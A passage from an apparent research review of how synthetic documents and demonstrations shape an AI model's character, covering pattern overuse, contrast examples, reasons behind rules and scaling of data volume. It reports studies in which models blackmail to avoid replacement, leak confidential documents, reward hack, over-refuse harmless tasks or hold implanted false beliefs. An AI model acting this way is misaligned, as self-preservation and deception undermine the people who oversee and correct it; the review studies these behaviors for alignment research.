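or 29 to 1 in favor of always asking. More examples of the same kind make this worse. Now add one example in which the assistant simply answers a clear question. If an assistant that always asks would do this once in a thousand times, the odds fall to about 1 to 35. Real training is much less tidy, and a single example won't usually undo 200. But the calculation shows why a set can grow without becoming more informative about when a trait applies.

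The team suspects that documents can have the same effect. If too many have the form "if X, then Y", where X is a situation that calls for the trait and Y is the trait, the model can learn "always Y". A short list of traits makes this more likely, because the writing model has to work a trait into every document, even where it doesn't belong. Their early documents also had a recurring plot in which a character criticizes Gemini and then realizes that Gemini was right. The team thinks this gave the model a confused signal.

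The same problem can arise in very large collections. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its roughly 940,000 training examples. One part of the data teaches the model to contradict false assumptions. It includes about 250 questions, fewer than one in 3,000 of all the training examples, that ask when someone invented something they did not invent. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims in the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Similarly, 220 examples about the model's own identity were enough for it to credit its developer, Ai2, with other companies' models.

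Wording can also become a cue for a model's behavior. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the Tülu 3 data, and 85% of those uses come from a single set of coding problems. When users wrote formally, the model tended to answer with code they hadn't asked for. Murray and colleagues found related failures in commercial models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

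Some patterns are harder to see because they involve no particular word or phrase. In their work on emergent misalignment, Li and colleagues kept the content of harmful training data the same and changed only its format, between requests for advice and coding tasks. This sharply changed how often the trained model misbehaved. A set of dilemmas from a hundred professions could therefore still be narrow if every one is written as a worried message from a user.

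The number of examples is also a poor guide to their effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examined emergent misalignment caused by training on harmful advice. Removing 20% of the harmful examples lowered the rate of misalignment by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones were removed. If good examples vary as much in their influence, two descriptions of the same length and apparent variety could produce quite different assistants.

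### Finding the patterns

Google DeepMind's team built a check to find such patterns before training.

1. Scan: a language model reads several batches of examples and lists the structures, turns of phrase and behaviors that recur within each batch.
2. Cluster: the team merges duplicates and keeps only the patterns that appeared in more than one scan.
3. Count: each remaining pattern becomes an instruction for an automatic grader, which counts how often it appears in a larger sample. A loose standard catches partial matches and a strict one catches only clear cases.

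The counting matters because a habit that is harmless in one answer, such as a sympathetic opening, may be a problem in a quarter of them. When the team's model did worse on a test in which it plays a therapist and another model plays a client with delusions, the researchers found that many training answers began by validating the user's feelings. They thought this could lead the model to accept the delusions as well.

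They tested the idea by removing those answers and training again. The share of answers with validating openings fell from 26% to 20%, but the model confirmed delusions about as often as before. Doing the same with answers that began by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user reduced that habit from 52% to 41%, again without a clear effect on the delusion test. So the model had picked up stylistic habits from the training data, but the habit they suspected wasn't causing the failure. Both habits remained common after filtering, which suggests that they also had other sources.

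The Tülu 3 results show a weakness in this check. A pattern found in one of several thousand examples may never recur within a batch, yet 250 such examples were enough to cause trouble. Murray and colleagues instead start from a strange answer and trace it back to the data. Their tool identifies what is wrong with the answer, finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers, and counts which features recur in the corresponding prompts. For the unwanted code, formal vocabulary appeared in the prompts in 831 of the 1,000 cases. This method can catch rare patterns, but only after training and if someone has noticed the behavior.

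Developers can also prevent some of the repetition when they write the data. Kutasov and colleagues noticed that many machine-written system prompts began with "You are", and that the imaginary users introduced themselves by name and sent long, well-organized messages. They told Claude to rewrite the prompts without these patterns. Real users tend to give less context and organize it less well, so a model trained only on tidy prompts might treat tidiness as a cue to behave ethically.

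### Cases where the trait should not show

The simplest remedy for an overused trait is to mix in ordinary data. Google DeepMind's team mixed their synthetic conversations into the normal chat training for Gemini 3 Flash. This worked much better than training on the synthetic conversations alone after normal training, which was more likely to make the model's behavior collapse in strange ways. Ordinary conversations include many requests for a recipe or a line of code, which give the model no reason to show any of the described traits. Slocum and colleagues mixed web text with their documents for a similar reason.

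But ordinary data mostly teaches the easy cases of when a trait does or doesn't apply. A recipe request won't teach Orrin to tell an invoice error from a figure that only looks wrong because the client uses a different tax year. To learn that, Orrin needs examples that closely resemble the trait's usual situations but call for a different response.

The invention questions are the best evidence that such examples work. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of false claims to reject and true claims to accept. Adding true claims in the same question format made the models less likely to deny true facts, and they still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Removing the false claims also reduced these denials, but a developer who wants the trait would usually rather add true claims, because the false claims teach the trait.

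Zhang and colleagues built this contrast into all their training data by pairing tasks that are nearly the same except for one fact that changes the right answer, such as whether someone has authorized the assistant to act. A model can't do well on both tasks in a pair by always refusing or always going ahead. They did not train a version without the pairs, so how much the contrast contributed is unknown.

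Another of their experiments shows a drawback of describing only one side of a character. They generated the training answers with different versions of the statement of values. A version that covered only safety and ethics reduced misbehavior the most, but the model's score on harmless tasks using the same tools fell from 76.6 to 66.8. With a chapter on being helpful, the score was 76.7.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for safety that mixes single requests, longer conversations, jailbreaks and tasks with tools. The requests range from harmless to harmful, with gray areas in between, so the training penalizes unnecessary refusals as well as harmful help. The developers drop tasks that the model already handles reliably, which also favors new cases over more of the same. After the same training, a model five times as large refused harmless requests about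 half as often, so a stronger model may need fewer examples to learn which requests to refuse.

Google DeepMind's team got their best results from a character description that explained how to trade traits off against each other and when not to follow them, though they did not test this change separately. Including such guidance still fits the stronger evidence from demonstrations, which favors varied settings, hard conflicts and near misses over a longer list of topics. If all 50 of Orrin's situations for this trait involve a real error that Orrin reports, another 50 of the same kind could teach the model to apologize for correct totals. It would be better for some of them to show a nervous client questioning a correct total, and Orrin checking the figures and standing by them.

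## When do reasons and inner detail matter more than range?

A developer can say more about each situation instead of adding new ones. A memo in which Orrin withdraws a wrong total could also explain why Orrin told the client, what it considered beforehand and how it reacted to losing the sale. The clearest evidence that this added detail can justify covering fewer situations comes from example conversations that kept the same scenarios and changed only the answers.

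### The same scenarios with better answers

Kutasov and colleagues collected about 10,000 conversations from their imitation honeypots and used a language model to discard any in which the assistant misbehaved. The remaining answers all showed the right conduct in situations very similar to the tests, yet training Claude Sonnet 4 on them lowered its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Selecting answers with the preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, worked even less well.

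The researchers then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the system prompt, which they removed before training. The most effective instruction told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, reject deception, argue openly against rules it found unjust and leave the final decision to humans. The resulting answers more often included reasoning about ethics and values, rather than just passing over the chance to misbehave. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations in every dataset, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

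In the published sample of a plain answer, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing boats reads emails suggesting that it sabotage a competing system. It discusses its goals and the competitor's poor safety record at length, then rules out sabotage in one sentence. In the published sample of the other kind, an assistant could falsify the data in an unfair performance comparison. It lists its duties not to deceive or break rules, agrees that the comparison is unfair, and decides to say so through the proper channels.

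Reasoning here means the explanation a user can read, because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning in all these datasets. This explanation may not be the whole cause of the improvement, because the second assistant also behaves better than the first by objecting openly and involving the people in charge. Claude Sonnet 4 also had little to learn from the plain answers, since it already behaved well in 78% of the tests and would probably have written similar answers anyway.

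The advice conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma, depended on the quality of the answers even more. Claude drafted each answer with a relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. A new instance of Claude then read the whole conversation alongside that part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. The researchers removed steps from this procedure one at a time:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehavior in honeypot tests |
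|---|---|
| None of these datasets | 22% |
| Imitation honeypots, well-behaved answers | 15% |
| Imitation honeypots, answers that also reason about values | about 3% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of the answers | 19% |
| Advice, without the rewrite of the users' requests | 2% |
| Advice, full procedure | about 1% |

The advice data barely helped when it used first-draft answers, so moving the dilemma from the AI to the user can't fully explain why the data was more efficient than the much larger set of imitation honeypots. The researchers conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their results more directly support the broader claim that the quality of the answers matters a great deal, because the final rewrite could have changed the assistant's recommendations as well as its explanations.

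For false facts, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that revision helped only modestly once the first drafts were sound. A model can state a baking temperature correctly on its first attempt, whereas good advice in a dilemma is harder to draft. The team at Google DeepMind also found critique and rewriting the most important stage and recommends saving the most expensive models for it. The team suggests that criticizing is easier than writing. In their experience, critiquing even a bad answer can lead to a better one than the same model would write in a single attempt, as long as the model may rewrite the answer from scratch.

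Kutasov and colleagues also give examples of how a model reasons in the blackmail test. Without the advice training, a typical model calls blackmail an ethical gray area and goes ahead, because being replaced would stop it from pursuing its goal. After the training, a model lists five options, including blackmail and spreading the gossip to the company's leaders, then decides to comply, noting that the chief executive approved the replacement. It adds that people should shut down an AI that is willing to blackmail them to avoid being shut down. The advice conversations never put the AI in this position, so the model seems to have learned a way of weighing options that it could apply to its own situation. These examples were selected, however, so the fall in the misbehavior rate is much better evidence.

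Explanations can also teach the wrong thing. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes how training on correct answers can still make a model more likely to game tests. In that work, 32% of the written reasoning behind the answers stated an intention to pass the tests.

### What narration can carry

A story can show things about a character that the character never says. For one experiment in *Story Imprinting*, a language model wrote dialogues in which one person helps another, either with a spreadsheet or through a hard time such as a bereavement. A second model then added narration. In some stories, the helper's hands go eagerly to the keyboard when spreadsheets come up, and in others they freeze. The helper gives good advice either way and never mentions liking or disliking the task. Two other models checked the narration, and the researchers dropped any story that stated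 a preference outright.

They trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of one kind or another, then had it choose between pairs of tasks:

| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films, books and the like |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets, dislikes emotional support | 66% | 61% |
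| Helper dislikes spreadsheets, likes emotional support | 16% | 32% |

Body language alone changed the assistant's stated choices. The preference spread to logic puzzles, which belonged to neither category of training task, but the dislike spread only slightly. The researchers found similar effects when they replaced the original tasks with Latin and botany, and with GPT-4.1.

The experiment doesn't compare body language with stating the preference plainly, so it doesn't show which works better. It also measured what the assistant chose, and an assistant that dislikes spreadsheets may still do them well. But it shows that inner detail affects a model even when the character's words stay the same. If Orrin hesitates and looks miserable before admitting each error, a developer who checks only what Orrin says will approve the stories. An assistant trained on them might then report its errors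 but prefer work where nobody can find them.

Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, in which an AI shows what they call good mental health: it sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. They deliberately had the narrator describe the AI's inner monologue or how it deals with its emotions. They reasoned that a model's knowledge of characters comes largely from human psychology, so a character with healthy habits of mind should behave in new situations as a healthy person would.

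Adding these stories to the other documents about Claude and the constitution reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary but difficult conversations with users. The researchers believe the psychological content matters, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. The extra text may also have helped, since the stories added 30 million tokens to the training data and the same team found that larger collections of documents lowered the blackmail rate. Separating these explanations would require a second set of stories with the same events and length but no description of inner life, much like the neutral set in *Story Imprinting*.

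The quality of the inner detail may matter too. *Guess What I am Thinking* (2025) reports that data on characters' thoughts improved a model's performance on every role-playing task tested, though the gains were moderate for recalling facts about a character and keeping a consistent tone. Carefully generated thoughts helped more than those a model produced in a single attempt.

### Letting the model describe itself

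A model that has partly learned a character can write the missing detail itself. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gave three small models 11 personas, such as a sarcastic one and a deeply caring one, each defined by about ten first-person statements. The researchers first trained the models to prefer in-character answers to their ordinary ones. Each model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, including letters and encyclopedia-style biographies, and held 2,000 conversations with itself. One version of Llama with a relaxed persona wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers trained each model on its own reflections and conversations, hoping to teach it details that the ten statements had left out.

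The researchers tested the trained model by having it continue a conversation that began with an answer from the original, untrained model, which tends to pull it out of character. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had written the continuation. Its F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of each persona's responses it identifies with the share of its predictions that are correct. Training on the reflections and conversations raised the score from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

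This is a large improvement, but the reflections and conversations also added 12,000 training examples. Maiya and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on an extra 12,000 ordinary in-character answers, and they suggest varying the amount and source of the material in future work.

Sturgeon and colleagues used the same procedure for the historical figures who defended their outdated beliefs most often, then used probes to test whether the model now internally represented those beliefs as true. Prompting and training on answers in the figure's voice had little effect on these representations. The fuller procedure had a somewhat larger effect, most clearly in the bigger model. Self-description may be part of what helps a character change what the model represents as true, as well as how it speaks.

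### Three motives for the same rules

None of these experiments changed the reasons for a character's behavior while leaving the behavior itself alone. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came much closer and found little benefit from reasons. They wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. All three contain the same five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, favor America, and avoid harm. They differ mainly in the motive for following the rules:

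- **Bare:** the constitution gives no reason.
- **Assigned:** the rules apply because the constitution assigns them, and a rule with no obvious point applies as firmly as any other.
- **Value-grounded:** the other four rules follow from loyalty to America. The model should be honest because Americans who rely on false information lose ground to foreign competitors, and it should prefer the listed cheeses because they support American producers.

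The researchers trained one model on each constitution. Each model trained on 25 million tokens of synthetic documents (13,000 to 14,300 documents), so the constitution with more reasons didn't get more text. The models then trained on about 5,100 questions and answers, of which about 2,050 concerned the constitution. Finally, they were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a Claude model checked their answers against the constitution.

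The three trained models learned their motives. When the researchers asked why they had recommended IBM over Fujitsu, the assigned-rules model cited its constitution and the value-grounded model cited benefits to America. But all three almost always picked the listed cheese or the American company, and in most other tests the motive made little difference to their behavior. For example, the original model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of harmful requests that the researchers had rewritten as math problems, and none of the three trained models did so for more than 1.4%. The motives also made little difference after further reinforcement learning that rewarded rule-breaking.

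Two tests produced larger differences:

| Model | Harmful actions as an email assistant | Answers to open questions flagged as subtly misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Bare rules | 6.5% | 32.5% |
| Assigned rules | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Value-grounded rules | 3.7% | 40.5% |

The email tests are a version of the honeypots that Kutasov and colleagues used. No model committed blackmail, but some forwarded confidential documents to outsiders. The bare and assigned models took harmful actions more often than the original, while the value-grounded model's increase was small enough to be due to chance. Having a reason might explain this difference, but so could chance in training, since the researchers trained only one model per constitution. The test prompts also told the model to serve American, British or Chinese interests, which may have affected a model devoted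 to America in ways that have little to do with understanding its rules.

The last column shows a possible drawback. Of the 81 answers flagged for the value-grounded model, 74 were politically sensitive, compared with 36 of 65 for the bare model. Khursheed and colleagues think their judge was too strict about pro-American answers to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so they don't count these as serious failures. Even so, loyalty to America seems to have become more prominent when it was the reason for everything else, including honesty and avoiding harm. All three constitutions told the model to favor America, but only the value-grounded one gave that loyalty this role.

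### What could reconcile the results

The two teams tested different kinds of depth. Kutasov and colleagues compared answers that worked through a dilemma with answers that mostly avoided it. All three of Khursheed and colleagues' models learned from examples that worked through the case. The researchers created these by telling gpt-oss-20b to analyze each request using the relevant parts of whichever constitution it had. The three sets of examples differed only in the motive behind the analysis. The reinforcement learning may have reduced even this difference, because the judge gave no reward to an answer that cited rules or values when the user hadn't asked for a reason.

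The motive in the value-grounded constitution was also one that few people would give. Pretraining had presumably exposed gpt-oss-20b to many ordinary reasons for being honest and not helping criminals, and the model could still use them when its constitution gave none. The experiment may therefore have compared an unusual reason with familiar ones, which would favor the bare rules.

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of outlook can affect how far good behavior spreads. They used four constitutions. Three were based on established ethical theories (judging acts by their consequences, following universal duties, and cultivating virtues), and the fourth described an assistant that exists to serve humans and defers to them. For each constitution, a large model revised answers to the same prompts, and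 the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 500 of the revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

In some versions, all 500 revised answers concerned a single topic, either harassment or illegal acts. This narrow training still made the models safer on a broad test, and they came to endorse the beliefs of the outlook behind the answers. But the outlooks that produced the safest models after broad training weren't always the ones whose effects spread best from narrow training. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that good behavior spreads further when pretraining has given the model a robust and coherent picture of the outlook. If so, a familiar motive should work better than an invented one. However, Del Pinal and colleagues' four constitutions could also call for different answers to the same prompt, whereas Khursheed and colleagues kept the rules the same.

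The choice of tests also matters. All of Khursheed and colleagues' constitutions forbid helping anyone cause serious harm, however a request is worded, so a model that follows this rule needs no further reason to refuse a weapons request disguised as a math problem. The cheese test covered only the twelve cheeses named in the constitutions, for which all three constitutions gave the same answer. Under the value-grounded constitution, the model would think better of a foreign cheese if production moved to Wisconsin, while the assigned version forbids any change to the list. The researchers didn't test this case, where the motives predict different answers.

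Model size could be another factor. gpt-oss-20b is much less capable than Claude Sonnet 4, so it may be worse at working out what a reason implies for a new case. The internal change that Sturgeon and colleagues found in the larger of their models fits this explanation, but nobody has run the three-constitution experiment on a larger model. A fairer test would also give the rules ordinary reasons, repeat each training run several times and focus on cases the rules leave open.

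### Where rules run out or conflict

Reasons should help most when the described behavior fits several motives that would lead to different behavior in a new situation. Suppose a developer describes Orrin pointing out its own errors in 50 routine situations. Orrin might do this because clients make decisions based on its figures, or because it wants to look trustworthy. Both motives fit all 50 situations, but only the first gives Orrin a reason to report an error that nobody else will ever notice. Describing another 50 routine situations wouldn't show which motive Orrin has, but a sentence explaining why it spoke up could.

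A reason can also settle a conflict between rules. Suppose explaining a wrong total would reveal another client's confidential prices. The rules to report errors and to keep secrets don't settle what Orrin should do. If the reason for reporting errors is to keep the client from relying on a wrong figure, Orrin can withdraw the total without explaining how the mistake happened. The developer could also write a document about this exact conflict, but clients will bring conflicts that nobody anticipated.

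This fits the Google DeepMind team's untested impression that trait descriptions work better when they explain trade-offs and exceptions. Before writing each document, the team also decided which trait it would show, what Gemini would do and why that action expressed the trait. The document had to make that reason clear, for example by quoting Gemini's explanation or describing the consequences.

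This planning also helps a developer combine depth with range, since each reason then appears in a particular event. For example, the same concern for the client could lead Orrin to speak up, wait an hour, or stand by a correct total. Ten documents with events like these would show the model what the reason implies, while ten abstract explanations of why honesty matters may add little more than ten paraphrases.

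Reasons add less when a rule already covers almost every case. If Orrin must write dates in one format, the developer can probably leave out the explanation and save tokens. An explanation could also do harm if it implies more than the developer wants. If the documents say that Orrin uses the American format out of loyalty to America, Orrin might also favor American suppliers, so the developer should check its recommendations.

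## How many documents does it take, and where do returns flatten?

Researchers have trained models on from a thousand documents about one character to several million about AIs in general. In the largest of these experiments, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch and mixed in documents about AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents about AIs that misbehave only in one marked context, hoping to confine bad habits learned later to that context. The table lists both alongside smaller experiments.

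| Experiment | What the text described | Amount | Model | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues | An invented character with two linked traits | 1,000 documents | Qwen3.5-9B | Second trait near 0% from documents alone, 49–93% after training on the first |
| Slocum and colleagues | One false fact | 40,000 documents, 20 million tokens | Llama 3.3 70B | Most plausible facts survived a four-turn debate |
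| Sheshadri and colleagues | One hidden behavior | 40,000 documents | Llama 3.3 70B | Behavior stronger than in the untrained model, after later training that included demonstrations |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude as a habitual reward hacker | 150 million tokens, used three times | A Haiku base model | Reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% |
| Baines and colleagues | A charter of seven rules | 190 million tokens | GLM-4.5-Air | Chose the charter over profit 90% of the time, after demonstrations that fitted both |
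| O'Brien and colleagues | AIs that misbehave only in a marked context | 300 million tokens | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Harmful advice outside that context in 21% of answers, compared with 49% without the documents |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, with some stories | Over 300 million tokens | A Claude base model | Blackmail fell from over 60% to 25% |
| Tice and colleagues | AIs behaving well in 2,671 situations | About 7.5 million documents, 5.5 billion tokens | A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained from scratch | Chose the worse of two actions 9% of the time, compared with 45% |

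These rows can't be read as a single curve, so they don't show that less text works better. Hahm and colleagues' small set led to rates of up to 93%, but their test asked directly about a trait after a strong cue. Kutasov and colleagues' 300 million tokens about Claude left a good deal of blackmail, but their test put the model in a situation that the documents never mentioned. Their base model also tended toward blackmail before the training, whereas Hahm and colleagues' models had no existing tendency against the invented traits.

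The experiments also differ in how much a model had to learn. Slocum and colleagues used 20 million tokens to teach a single fact. Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens, or about two million for each situation. A constitution covers many topics, and there is no obvious way to count them. Familiarity matters too. A hundred stories in a set of 6,000 were enough to change how an assistant treated rude users, probably because the helpers in those stories resembled the assistant.

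Some studies use a customary number of documents. Sheshadri and colleagues adopted Slocum and colleagues' procedure, including its 40,000 documents, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used 10,000 per fact for its standard models. These amounts worked in some sense, but only experiments that vary the number of documents can show how many fewer would have been enough.

### From 500 documents to 40,000

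Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents about each of six false facts. The models typically began to treat a fact as true between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. With 10,000 documents, they already answered open and multiple-choice questions mostly as if the more plausible facts were true. For facts that blatantly contradicted the model's knowledge, results kept improving up to 40,000 documents. Results also kept improving up to 40,000 on a harder test, which confronted the model with the detailed master descriptions.

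In this experiment, more documents also meant more training, because the model went through each set once. For plausible facts, the extra training probably explains most of the benefit, since 2,000 documents did as well as 40,000 when the amount of training was the same. Only the blatantly false facts clearly needed a larger number of different documents.

The number of documents needed also depends on the training method. Slocum and colleagues usually trained an adapter instead of the whole model. With the smallest possible adapter, one pass through 40,000 documents worked much worse than usual, but ten passes worked well. A poor result after one pass therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model needs more documents.

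Like the earlier revisions for consistency and directness, changing the kind of text affected the result even when the amount of text stayed the same. Documents such as articles and reports worked better than plain explanations of the fact with no fictional setting. Example chats worked as well as documents, but only if the model learned to predict both the user's lines and the assistant's. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, though this often made the documents more generic too.

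Slocum and colleagues also found a way to predict which facts would be difficult to teach. Before training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and measured how much probability it assigned to the false answer and to the true one. Across 24 facts, these probabilities explained about 60% of the variation on most of their later tests. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility predicted much less. A developer could try the same method with traits, though nobody has tested whether it works for character. If, before training, the model gives almost no probability to the option in which Orrin reports an error to an angry client, that trait will probably need more text than one whose option already has moderate probability.

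### More text about Claude

An Anthropic study by Kutasov and colleagues comes closest to measuring how a real assistant's character changes with the amount of training text. They trained models on different amounts of text about Claude's constitution, gave them all the same generic chat training, and ran the blackmail test. The blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. The 25% rate in the table comes from a varied set of just over 300 million tokens. A large mix with more emphasis on stories about admirable AIs did better, lowering the rate from 65% to 19%.

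The researchers report no plateau and expect more text to help further. Much smaller amounts also help, since 14 million tokens of stories alone significantly reduced misbehavior in honeypot tests. But even with the best mix, the model still resorted to blackmail in almost one run out of five. A developer who changes only the volume may need much more text to remove the rest.

The sets differed slightly in content as well as size, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from volume. The researchers expect the content differences to matter little, but adding stories about emotionally healthy AIs reduced misbehavior by up to a factor of 3, almost as much as the whole drop from 65% to 19% (a factor of 3.4). If the larger sets contained a higher share of such stories, that could explain some of the improvement. Training on random samples of the largest set would isolate the effect of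 size.

O'Brien and colleagues found that more text can also make things worse. Their documents described AIs that give dangerous advice while in a research mode and behave normally otherwise. The mode's name was an invented token, so the model had no earlier associations with it. After ordinary chat training, the researchers trained the model on 18,447 examples of harmful advice, with a system prompt saying it was in this mode. They then tested it without the prompt. A model that had accepted the description should have gone back to giving good advice.

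Researchers tested amounts from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens on nine models with 120 billion parameters. Ten million tokens had little effect, 300 million worked best, and larger amounts could make results worse. One possible reason is that the documents contain many samples of harmful advice, so a larger set gives the model more practice at writing it. A description containing only good behavior would not have this problem, so its results might not start to worsen at the same point.

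The best amount for one model may not carry over to another. O'Brien and colleagues could not reliably reproduce their results on a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and they suspect the method is sensitive to training settings. Baines and colleagues found no effect from their charter on the behavior of a 4-billion-parameter model at 1, 5 or 50 million tokens, although larger models did respond to it.

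In the larger models, Baines and colleagues varied the amount of descriptive text from one million to one billion tokens, and how many of the later examples favored the charter or profit. Changing the examples affected the models' choices more than even large changes in the amount of description. The researchers then increased what the models had to give up to follow the charter. Models whose examples fit both motives kept following it. But in tests with 190 million to one billion tokens of description, models stopped following it as the sacrifice grew if 2% of their examples favored profit. Adding description may be an inefficient way to offset a few later examples that favor profit.

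### Equal gains from each doubling

The clearest measurement of diminishing returns comes from a test of knowledge. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a small model, Llama 3 8B, the contents of 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in total. Training on the texts themselves did not help. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them went from 39.5% to 38.2%.

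The researchers then had GPT-4 expand the texts using a procedure they call EntiGraph. GPT-4 first lists the important people, places and ideas in a text. It then takes two or three at a time and writes about how they are related in that text. A list of 30 items contains 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so GPT-4 can keep producing new material long after plain paraphrasing would have become repetitive.

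This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as much text as the originals, and training on it raised accuracy to 56.2%. To see how the gain depended on the amount, Yang and colleagues also trained models on random samples of different sizes. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, N:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₂ N

Here b is the number of percentage points gained each time the amount of text doubles. The pattern held up to the full 455 million tokens. Plain paraphrases of the books improved accuracy more slowly. The researchers stopped producing them at 38 million tokens, by which point EntiGraph was clearly ahead, so the results don't show that paraphrasing had reached a plateau.

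A curve of this kind is easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Orrin reports its errors in 40% of test situations after training on 10 million tokens, and that each doubling adds five points:

| Tokens | Errors reported | Gain per additional million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40% | |
| 20 million | 45% | 0.50 points |
| 40 million | 50% | 0.25 points |
| 80 million | 55% | 0.13 points |
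| 160 million | 60% | 0.06 points |
| 320 million | 65% | 0.03 points |

On a graph with an ordinary horizontal axis, the first doubling takes up about 3% of the width and the last takes up more than half. Each raises the line by five points, so it climbs steeply at the left and looks almost flat at the right. Adding 20 million tokens to a set of 300 million should gain only about half a point. A test with 1,000 situations has a margin of error of about three points, so it would probably show no improvement, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the model had learned all it could. Doubling the set would be a much better test.

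The curve can still be a good reason to stop adding documents. Slocum and colleagues paid $80 for 20 million tokens. At that rate, the first doubling in the table costs $40 and the last costs $640. Getting from 65% to 100% would take another seven doublings, or about 41 billion tokens, even if the gains continued that far.

### Why the curve bends

Yang and colleagues explain the shape with a simplified mathematical model. They treat the books as a network in which the text directly links some pairs of items. The language model knows only the links that its training text has stated. Each new document picks two items at random. If a chain of links in the books connects them, the document writes out the chain and states the direct link between its two ends. After t documents, the share of all possible links that the model knows is roughly

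p + C(1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

The books already state a share p of the links, and a reader could deduce a further share C from those stated links. The deducible links fall into groups, numbered k, by how often they come up, and group k contains a share μ(k) of them. Any one document has a chance aₖ of stating a particular link from group k, so the chance that none of t documents states it is (1 − aₖ)ᵗ.

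The three phases show up in a small invented case. Suppose there are three equal groups of deducible links, with chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 per document:

| Documents | Deducible links covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

At first almost everything is new, so two documents cover nearly twice as much as one. Once the common links are mostly covered, the rarer ones take more documents to find. Coverage then grows logarithmically, rising about 30 points with each tenfold increase from 10 to 1,000 documents. By 10,000 documents the curve is flat because nothing is left to add.

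Yang and colleagues chose a logarithmic curve for the middle phase partly because it matched their data, and they note that other steadily slowing curves would also satisfy their proof. The flat phase is a prediction, since accuracy was still rising when their experiment ended.

GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote the training text, so Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, asks whether the improvement was genuine learning or just the smaller model picking up abilities from GPT-4. Imitation can't easily explain all of the improvement, because the smaller model ended up above the 51.3% that GPT-4 scored when answering without the books. But a developer with a weaker writing model may not get the same gain per doubling.

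All of this concerns factual questions about books, so applying the curve to character is an inference. The falling blackmail rate in Kutasov and colleagues' work is compatible with equal gains per doubling but doesn't establish them. The mathematical model also assumes that a language model only memorizes what it has seen, while a developer who describes a character is counting on it to generalize. If the language model can infer Orrin's behavior in many situations from a few, the curve might flatten much earlier and at a higher level. But the language model might also memorize every sentence about Orrin and still not behave as they describe, and then the curve for knowledge would be a poor guide to behavior.

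In the mathematical model, the plateau depends on what the original texts imply, and rewriting them can't raise it. That part of the explanation probably does carry over to character descriptions. If Orrin's master description doesn't state or imply how Orrin responds to a colleague's mistake, a million documents based on it can't settle the question. The writing model may make up an answer, but it may be a different one each time.

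*OdysSim* (2026) found similarly slow returns in a different task, training models to simulate human behavior. Increasing the training data from about 250 million to 4 billion tokens, or four doublings, lowered perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by only another 4–6%. Again, this doesn't test whether a model acts like a described character, but it shows that small gains can continue through several doublings of the data.

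### Early or late in training

The effect of the same documents can also depend on when in training they are used. Tice and colleagues pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of generally higher-quality text. In the main version, they added about 1% more text to both stages, made up of documents in which an AI faces a tempting but harmful option, has a reason to avoid it, and chooses the good option instead. On test questions that posed similar choices, the rate of harmful choices fell from 45% to 9%. On a second group of questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, it fell from 40% to 6%.

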